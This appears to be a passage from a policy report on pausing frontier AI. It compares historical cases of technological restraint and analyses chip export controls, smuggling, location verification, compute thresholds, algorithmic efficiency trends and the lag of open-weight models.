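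He Jiankui's experiment shows that a small team can break a ban before the authorities notice. But doing so gave neither him nor China a lasting advantage, so other countries had no reason to rush to copy him. Parents can also usually avoid passing on a genetic disease without editing, by having doctors test embryos and choose a healthy one. The restraint may not last, since several American start-ups said in 2025 that they planned to research embryo editing.

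### Nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The pause lasted almost three years. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union prepared in secret to resume, began testing again in September 1961 and two months later exploded the largest bomb in history. The moratorium had no binding terms, and the Americans had almost no warning that Soviet testing would resume.

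In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. By then people had good reason to fear fallout. An American test in 1954 had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died, and scientists were finding radioactive strontium in children's teeth. Lawrence Wittner's *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) argues that public protest did much to push governments to accept the moratorium and the treaty. The treaty covered only tests that its members could detect from a distance. Aircraft could pick up radioactive debris from an atmospheric test thousands of kilometres away. Underground tests were easy to confuse with earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on inspections.

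All three governments therefore kept testing underground, and the superpowers built tens of thousands more warheads. France and China did not sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980. A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996, when computer simulation could replace some testing and the United States and Russia had data from more than 1,700 explosions. The treaty has never formally taken effect, but more than 300 stations monitor for explosions. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

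The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was good for public health but did little to stop the arms race. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if it limited only the largest training runs and developers moved their research to methods that were harder to detect.

### Biological weapons

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons without waiting for any other country to do the same. His advisers considered such weapons unreliable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing these weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, but it has no inspectors to check compliance.

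The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes a network that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

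This is the most worrying precedent for AI. A laboratory that develops a vaccine can look much like one that develops a weapon, just as a data centre looks the same from outside whether it serves an old chatbot or trains a dangerous new model. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections the United States could not prove that it wasn't. The precedent is also a warning to supporters of SURA, because Nixon's example helped produce a treaty but did not persuade his main rival to stop.

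### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe to handle and useful in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but industry resisted wider controls. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

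Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs. They signed it two weeks before researchers announced strong direct evidence that these chemicals caused the Antarctic hole. Later amendments required a complete phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, richer members paid into a fund to help poorer ones comply, and every country in the UN eventually joined.

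According to Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), chemical companies largely stopped looking for CFC substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and made rapid progress after governments committed to cuts. The book rejects the common belief that the agreement was easy because the companies already had substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, fought controls for years but announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, by which time it could expect to sell the replacements.

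Governments report how much ozone-depleting gas they produce, and scientists can check the totals by measuring the air. Smugglers still sold CFCs in the 1990s. Researchers caught another violation in 2018, but only after emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years. A study the following year traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards.

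### How AI compares

| | Commercial value when restraint began | Military value | Who had to hold back | Can outsiders see a violation? | Early evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Small but promising | Possible | A small group of laboratories | Hardly | None |
| Human cloning and embryo editing | Small | Very little | Laboratories and clinics in many countries | Often only after a birth | Deaths and defects in animals; editing errors |
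| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Very little | Very high | Three countries, later five | Yes, from far away | Radioactive fallout |
| Biological weapons | None, but related research is valuable | Uncertain | Any country with modern microbiology | Seldom | Few known attacks |
| CFCs | High | Small | A few dozen producers | Yes, after a delay | Antarctic ozone loss |
| Frontier AI | Extremely high | High | A small number of companies, mostly in two countries | Large data centres, but not what runs on them | Break-ins by agents, but no catastrophe |

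No other row has both high commercial value and high military value. The CFC case shows that governments can override a profitable industry, but DuPont had something else to sell. During a halt, AI companies would have only their existing models, which could not provide the growth their investors expect. A government that wants military superiority over its rivals may have no substitute at all.

An AI pause would have the advantage of needing few participants to agree. Fewer companies can train a frontier model today than made CFCs in 1987, and it is easier to negotiate with a few companies than with every microbiology laboratory in the world. This advantage will disappear if training becomes much cheaper.

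A pause doesn't require visible damage, since Berg's group acted before anyone had been hurt. But their seven-month delay was a small sacrifice for scientists who expected to continue. Longer or more expensive restraint mostly followed something that ordinary people could understand, such as poisoned fishermen or a hole in the ozone layer. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed specialists but did not kill anyone. Condon reports that President Trump, who thinks fears about AI are overblown, said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

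### Are the successful cases a fair sample?

Restraint has also failed in important cases, though people who favour it naturally choose examples in which it worked. In October 1949 a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government not to develop the hydrogen bomb. President Truman overruled it three months later, largely because he feared the Soviet Union would build one first. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of similar design in 1955. This case resembles AI more closely than cloning does, because a rival was close behind and the winner stood to gain a great deal of power.

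Scholars of technological restraint reply that the sample is also biased in the other direction. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint is more common than people assume. A project that officials quietly abandoned may leave only a few files in an archive, so it is less likely to be known than a weapon that a government built.

Katja Grace, who ran the surveys of AI researchers, gives more examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), including nuclear power and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators kept those vaccines out of human trials for decades. The vaccine case is good evidence that societies can hold back something very valuable, though it also suggests that they sometimes should not. Neither example involved a rival power that would gain a decisive military advantage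 by going ahead.

Grace also questions whether racing towards dangerous AI is as attractive as it looks. The expected value of a technology depends on the chance that it goes wrong, and a superintelligence that its makers cannot control would be worth nothing to them. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to stop. It would not have had that reason with the hydrogen bomb, which was useful to its owner as a threat. But as in the two-player model of the race, leaders who do not believe in the danger have much the same reason to race as Truman did.

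## How do controls on chips and training runs work?

Governments that want to influence AI development have good reason to start with hardware, because chips are physical objects that officials can count and very few companies can make good ones. Training methods are harder to control, since a researcher can email them to anyone. Specialists call the hardware approach compute governance. The controls now in force are mostly meant to keep advanced chips from China, and they place almost no limit on what American developers do with theirs.

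### A supply chain with few suppliers

Nvidia designs AI chips and sends the designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits using machines from the Dutch company ASML. The processors need stacks of very fast memory beside them, and computer makers then build both into servers.

| Step | Leading company | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML | 100% |
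| Contract chip manufacturing | TSMC | 70% of revenue in 2025, and more for the most advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | 60%, with Samsung and Micron making most of the rest |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia | Over 60% of the world's AI computing power in early 2026 |

The manufacturing share comes from the market research firm TrendForce and the design share from Epoch AI. The memory share comes from *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by Introl, a company that sells data-centre services.

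The United States can control much of this chain even though most of the factories are abroad. Its export law covers some foreign-made chips if their makers use American technology, and nearly all chipmakers do. The Commerce Department can therefore forbid TSMC from making an advanced chip for a Chinese company. The Dutch government controls ASML's exports and has not let it ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China.

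If the supply of new chips were cut off, companies would still have the chips they already own. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips had as much computing power as 15 million units of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023.

### How many chips does a large training run need?

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. During training it spends much of its time waiting for data from other chips, so it performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so finishing in that time takes about 29,000 chips.

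Each chip draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server, network and cooling. The whole run therefore needs about 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Nvidia's B300, one of its main AI chips in 2026, is roughly two and a half times as fast as the chips in this run.

| | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful operations per second | 4 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
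| Chips needed for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 29,000 | 11,600 |
| Power per chip, with everything around it | 1.4 kW | 2.1 kW |
| Power for the whole run | 40 MW | 24 MW |
| Chips needed if the run can take a year | 7,900 | 3,200 |

A building that draws 24 megawatts is hard to hide from an electricity company. But a developer willing to wait a year could train the model with less than 7 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres use. Better algorithms also reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability.

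The calculation also implies that a government's records would have to be nearly complete. A run on 29,000 H100s uses only 0.2% of the world's AI computing power. If officials tracked 99% of that power, the untracked 1% would equal 150,000 H100s, enough for five such runs at once. But the chips would have to be in the same place or closely linked, and stray chips seldom are.

### What each control can stop

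| Control | What it can stop | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Sales of chips to particular countries or companies | In law |
| Reporting of large runs | Nothing directly, but officials get a warning | In law in the EU; the US dropped its version in 2025 |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Renting chips under a false identity | Partly in law, through export rules |
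| Chip registry | Unnoticed resale or disappearance of chips | Proposal |
| Location verification | Moving chips to a forbidden country unnoticed | In commercial use; a US bill would require it |
| Limits built into hardware | Using chips in large groups, or without a current permit | Research prototypes and proposals, apart from slower chips made for export |
| Shutting down a data centre | Any training there | Physically possible, but no AI law provides for it |

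In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about planned training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office. This kind of reporting rule relies on developers' honesty unless officials can check the reports against other evidence, such as chip sales or electricity use.

Cloud providers could supply some of that evidence. A provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it can calculate the most compute the customer could have used, without reading the customer's data. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training very capable models, but it never finished the rule. A developer could still split its work between several providers or rent through shell companies, so providers would need to find out who was behind each customer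 and compare records with each other.

A registry would list every advanced chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would update it whenever they sold one. Inspectors could visit a data centre and count its chips against the registry. Location verification would make many of those visits unnecessary. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 750 kilometres away and cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem nearer without stealing the key. If someone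 unplugs the chip from the internet, officials learn that it is missing but not where it has gone.

Nvidia already sells a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and it covers more than 100,000 of them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. That is a small fraction of the millions Nvidia sells each year. On 30 November the company said it would make the tool compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips.

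The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require checks like these by law. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists acceptable methods, including regular audits at the customer's site, certificates from American operators, and timed signals to a trusted server. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this, but two weeks later it decided to make its own tool compulsory, which suggests that basic tracking is feasible.

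### Limits inside the chip and at the power supply

Chips could also enforce rules themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, examines two designs. Under "offline licensing", a chip would stop working after a certain amount of use unless its owner got a new digital permit. Under the "fixed set" design, chips could exchange data quickly only within a small group, to prevent anyone from combining thousands of them to train a frontier model.

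Nvidia's experience suggests that weak limits do not last. In 2021 it halved the mining speed of some gaming cards to discourage cryptocurrency miners from buying them. It accidentally released software that removed the limit from one card, and outsiders defeated the restriction completely the following year. Nvidia also made a chip for China, the H800, with slower connections between chips to satisfy American export rules. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow connections and trained a strong model on about 2,000 H800s.

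A limit built deep into the chip's circuits would be harder to remove, but a foreign government that had the chip would have years to try. Designers also need several years to bring a new chip to market, and the limits would not apply to the millions of chips sold before then. Hardware limits are therefore unlikely to be much use in a crisis before 2030.

Cutting off the electricity stops any chip. In 2021 China ordered cryptocurrency miners to shut down their machines, which, like AI data centres, use a lot of electricity and specialised chips. Researchers at Cambridge University found that China's recorded share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from nearly half to zero within a few months. By September it was back to about a fifth because some miners were working in secret, while others had moved abroad. A frontier AI developer could not hide as easily as bitcoin miners, whose machines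 can work separately in small sheds. But it might move if another country offered it electricity and protection.

### Four years of changing export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It has changed its policy several times since.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
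| October 2022 | Licences required for the best AI chips and for advanced chipmaking tools going to China |
| October 2023 | Limits tightened to cover the H800 and similar chips |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment added |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule creates worldwide licensing for chips and for some model weights |
| April 2025 | Sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China, blocked |
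| May 2025 | Trump administration says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Administration promises licences for the H20 |
| January 2026 | China can apply for the H200, a much better chip |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad; Diffusion Rule repealed |

Allowing H200 sales to China was a large concession. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the chip as about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip that Chinese companies could legally buy. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials judge each application individually instead of presuming refusal. The seller may ship at most half as many of the chips to China as to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test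 samples of each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, argued that controlled sales would strengthen American technology.

Chinese companies ordered more than two million Nvidia H200 chips, according to *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* (Kozlowskyj, 2026). Working together, they could perform 10^26 operations in about a day and a half. Introl's *The H200 Paradox* reports that the State Department then held up shipments for a security review. A House committee voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban exports of Nvidia's better Blackwell chips to China for two years and let Congress block later licences. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that this bill and the Chip Security Act would go into the Senate's annual defence bill.

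Until November, Chinese companies could avoid many of these restrictions by renting chips in other countries. The new rule gets around Commerce's old advice that remote access is not an export by regulating the chips instead. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre if they know it provides a large amount of computing power to Chinese-owned customers. Data centres that already serve such customers at that scale have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

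The rule defines a large amount as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s. A developer with that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule should stop a frontier run at a single site. A Chinese company would need about 38 sites just below the limit to match the 29,000 chips in the earlier example, and the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one.

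The rule has two weaknesses. It applies only to sellers who know what the data centre is for, though export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. It also relies on foreign governments and companies to find out who the customers really are. The House bill on remote access passed 369–22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but has not become law.

### How many chips do smugglers get through?

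Nobody knows how many restricted AI chips are smuggled into China, because successful smugglers leave few records. The best-known estimate, by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist in the CNAS report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They worked mainly from public reports of smuggling networks and sales, and had to guess how much those reports missed. The Financial Times later examined sales contracts and company filings and concluded that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025. At the prices it found, about $500,000 for a server with eight B200s, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips.

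By the median estimate, the chips smuggled in 2024 would be enough for nearly five of the runs described above if someone collected them in a few large clusters, but most smuggled chips probably go to many different buyers. The smuggling that officials catch is a poor guide to the total, but it shows that the trade is large. By November 2026, federal prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations involving semiconductors worth billions of dollars.

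The most important case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 over possible diversion of chips. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

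Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found no offence, but investigations continue. It also reports that they barred Alice Huang from returning to the country. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges as of 1 December.

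A headline displayed alongside The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* refers to more than $7 billion of chip sales to China. At an assumed $35,000 per chip, that would be 200,000 chips, more than the median estimate of all smuggling in 2024.

Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, two days after House members questioned him privately for more than 11 hours. He had long denied that Nvidia's best chips were reaching China illegally. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told senators he now believed smugglers were taking computers containing the chips to China, but that Nvidia had obeyed the law. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia. Senators were not satisfied, and they expect Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to testify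 on 17 December.

The hearing also showed how little a chip designer may know about its products after the first sale. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who sell servers to cloud companies, who rent them to customers. "The challenge of knowing your end users is a real problem," Jensen Huang said. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) adds that Nvidia learned after the investigation began that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres. Compulsory location checks would have made such a refusal count against Megaspeed immediately. They would not have shown who Megaspeed's customers were, so location checks and customer checks work better together.

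### Do the controls push China to make its own chips?

Critics argue that export controls encourage China to replace American chips, and that Washington would eventually lose its influence as a result. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* reports that Beijing wants domestic self-sufficiency in AI hardware by 2027. If it succeeds, the American government will no longer be able to slow Chinese AI by withholding chips.

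China is still far from making enough chips to replace those it wants to buy. Introl estimates that the Chinese company Huawei can make at most 275,000 to 300,000 Ascend chips in 2026, because Chinese factories can't make enough high-bandwidth memory. It also cites estimates that only 5–20% of the Ascend chips made in China work, compared with 60–80% of the Nvidia Blackwell chips made at TSMC. These are a vendor's figures from early in the year, but even twice the estimated output would be well below the two million H200s that Chinese companies ordered.

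One year of China's chip production would still be enough for frontier training. An Ascend 910C runs at about 80% of an H100's speed, so 36,000 of them could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days if they worked together as efficiently as Nvidia's chips do. That production would supply about eight such runs at once. Export controls therefore limit how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many customers they can serve, but can no longer prevent them from training a model with that much computation.

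China was also trying to make its own chips long before 2022, and it has not always accepted American ones when they were available. Roy (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks said China was rejecting the H200. If Beijing wants self-sufficiency anyway, selling it more chips will not change that goal and will help its developers in the meantime. Controls on memory and chipmaking machines look more useful than controls on chips, because they slow China's effort to replace American chips. But they have gaps too, and before 2025 TSMC unknowingly made a large number of processors for Huawei through an intermediary.

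The controls have probably left Chinese developers with less compute without keeping their models far behind American ones. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. But Moonshot AI came close to the American leaders. Smuggling, rented chips, better algorithms and distillation may all have helped. The American lead might be even smaller without the controls, but nobody can observe what would have happened, so estimates of their effect depend heavily on assumptions.

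### Trade and surveillance

The November rule also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but generally exempts companies with American headquarters. A Malaysian company that wants to build a data centre may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. Commentary published by Mondaq reports the objection that overzealous controls could alienate partners and lead them to buy from rivals. The administration replies that chips have been reaching China through countries like these. That justifies checking buyers there, but not treating local and American buyers so differently. Location verification could reduce the burden, because an exporter that could later confirm where the chips were might trust a buyer more readily.

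Frequent rule changes also make it hard to plan data centres, which take years to build. In 2025 the government banned the H20 chip, and within three months had promised to allow it again.

The risk of surveillance depends on what a chip reports. A timed signal reveals roughly where a chip is, and a data centre's location is not usually secret. A chip that recorded what its owner was computing could expose trade secrets, and one that accepted remote commands would be a target for hackers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and argued that "kill switches" would endanger everyone who used the chips. The rules pose little risk to ordinary people's privacy as long as they cover only data-centre chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. But a remote shutdown feature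 would strengthen the case for buying Chinese chips, because foreign governments have good reason to avoid hardware that the US government could turn off.

### Who builds AI, and whether anyone does

For someone who wants to slow AI down, the main problem with today's controls is that they are meant to determine who can build frontier models. The White House responded to the December hearing by saying that "America's most advanced chips must go to U.S. SI innovators" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). The January rule requires exporters to show that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers. Such rules may slow Chinese developers while making more chips available to American ones.

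Slower Chinese progress could still make an American slowdown easier, since Bessent's objection to pausing is that China would catch up. But so far politicians have used America's lead as a reason to keep racing. Senator Tim Scott opened the hearing by saying that sitting out the race "is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, was unusual in also calling for limits on AI development itself.

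The same tools could serve a general slowdown, or help two governments check compliance with a treaty. A government that knew where the large clusters were, who rented them and for how long could cap the compute that any developer used. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Dario Amodei suggested limiting the compute that companies use to make models more capable, but now prefers to block models that become too capable without adequate safeguards. Parekh points out that a cap on compute would directly reduce demand for chips, which gives Nvidia and its investors a strong reason to oppose one. A cap would also need a new law, because export controls do not cover training by American companies at home.

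## How quickly could compute controls lose their hold?

A cap on training compute limits how much computation goes into a model, not what the model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, and chips keep getting cheaper. A fixed cap therefore allows more capable models every year, and officials enforcing a halt have to find ever smaller groups of chips.

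### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose that a certain capability takes C₀ FLOP to train today, and that the amount needed falls by a factor of *g* every year. The time until a smaller amount, C₁, is enough is then:

t = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln(g)

The thresholds in California and New York are 10^26 FLOP. If *g* is 3, a run of 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of that, will match today's run of 10^26 in ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years. If *g* is 10, it will take 2 years. Counted from December 2026, the dates are early 2031 and late 2028.

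The smaller run needs about 290 H100 chips for 100 days, under the same assumptions that gave 29,000 chips for the larger one. At $3 an hour per chip, it costs about $2 million instead of $200 million. The 140,000 chips that smugglers may have taken to China in 2024 would be enough for nearly 500 such runs at once. A foreign data centre just under the November export rule's limit of about 760 H200s could finish one in less than six weeks.

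Cheaper chips add to the problem, but not as much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. If *g* is 3, the price of matching an old model falls by a factor of 3.9 each year, so it drops a hundredfold in 3.4 years instead of 4.2.

### How fast is the requirement falling?

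The figure of 3 comes mainly from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which makes *g* about 2.7. The study did not cover improvements in later stages of training.

Most newer estimates are higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to AI development, tracked the least compute that models from 2023 to 2025 had used to reach each level of capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that this compute falls by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and estimates a factor of about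 9, with a range of 3 to 40. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 but treats that number as very uncertain.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the figure | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Epoch AI's 80% range | 6.6 | Mid-2033 |
| 3 times | The 2024 study, rounded | 4.2 | Early 2031 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 | Late 2028 |
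| 20 times | MIRI's expectation for the coming year | 1.5 | Mid-2028 |
| 50 times | High end of Epoch AI's 80% range | 1.2 | Early 2028 |

The range is this wide because companies seldom disclose their training compute, and benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful for comparing models over many years. A few unusual cases can therefore distort a trend. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of about 240 million in a year.

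Researchers also dispute what these studies measure. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without individual innovations, and could explain less than a hundredfold gain at that scale, even after adding results from other studies. They attribute most of the rest to two changes that help more as compute grows. One was the switch from an older type of network to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

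If they are right, small hidden runs benefit less from new methods than large ones do. Part of the measured progress would also stop if developers stopped building bigger clusters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capability only until they outgrow the available compute. Epoch AI interprets the experiments as showing a yearly gain of about 2.2 times at 10^23 FLOP, which would delay the hundredfold fall until 2032.

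But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so applying their results to real models requires a huge extrapolation. Researchers may also have developed methods that suit large clusters because that was the hardware they had. Under a cap, they would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work on small clusters. The findings are a good reason not to assume that a tenfold yearly fall would continue down to a single chip. They are weaker evidence about a run of 10^24 FLOP, which is far larger than any of the experiments.

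### New capabilities still need big clusters

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Their training compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. But far below the frontier, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold among the major developers, and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included.

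A halt enforced through chips would therefore fail to contain existing capabilities first. Officials could still stop anyone from training a model far beyond today's best, even as hidden groups slowly caught up with what OpenAI and Anthropic can do now. Whether that is good enough depends on how dangerous today's capabilities turn out to be.

The study's data end in March 2025, and compute may matter somewhat less now. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis of why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

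Better algorithms also help the companies with the most chips. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the leaders get both more compute and better methods. Their lead is reassuring when the threat is hacking, because defenders will usually have stronger models than attackers, but less so if a model can help someone make a pathogen, because a better model elsewhere doesn't make the pathogen less deadly. During a halt, the leaders also would not be using their extra chips to stay ahead.

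### How far behind are open-weight models?

A compute threshold applies to training, so it doesn't restrict a finished model that anyone can download. When a dangerous capability appears in the best closed models, governments therefore have at most as long to act as open-weight models take to catch up, unless they stop developers from training and publishing those open-weight models.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag by looking up when a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026.

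Hacking tests show a longer lag. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, had not closed the gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, an earlier version of the current leader, could not take full control of the target program in any of 41 tests, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind in dangerous skills than general benchmarks suggest.

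The lag may also grow again. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that it moves in cycles, growing when a leading company makes a breakthrough and shrinking as others work out how it was done.

Current thresholds would miss some of these models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the thresholds in European and Californian law. The model scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 scored by GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier and probably took about ten times as much compute. American officials could restrict open-weight releases directly, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer and decided against it.

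### Learning from a stronger model

One way for companies with few chips to keep up is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of the same thing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

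Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, on patchy evidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar performance several-fold. Distillation does not take much data. About 4 billion tokens, or pieces of text, were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A developer that blocked 95% of such copying could still let through enough text for a competitor to distil its model.

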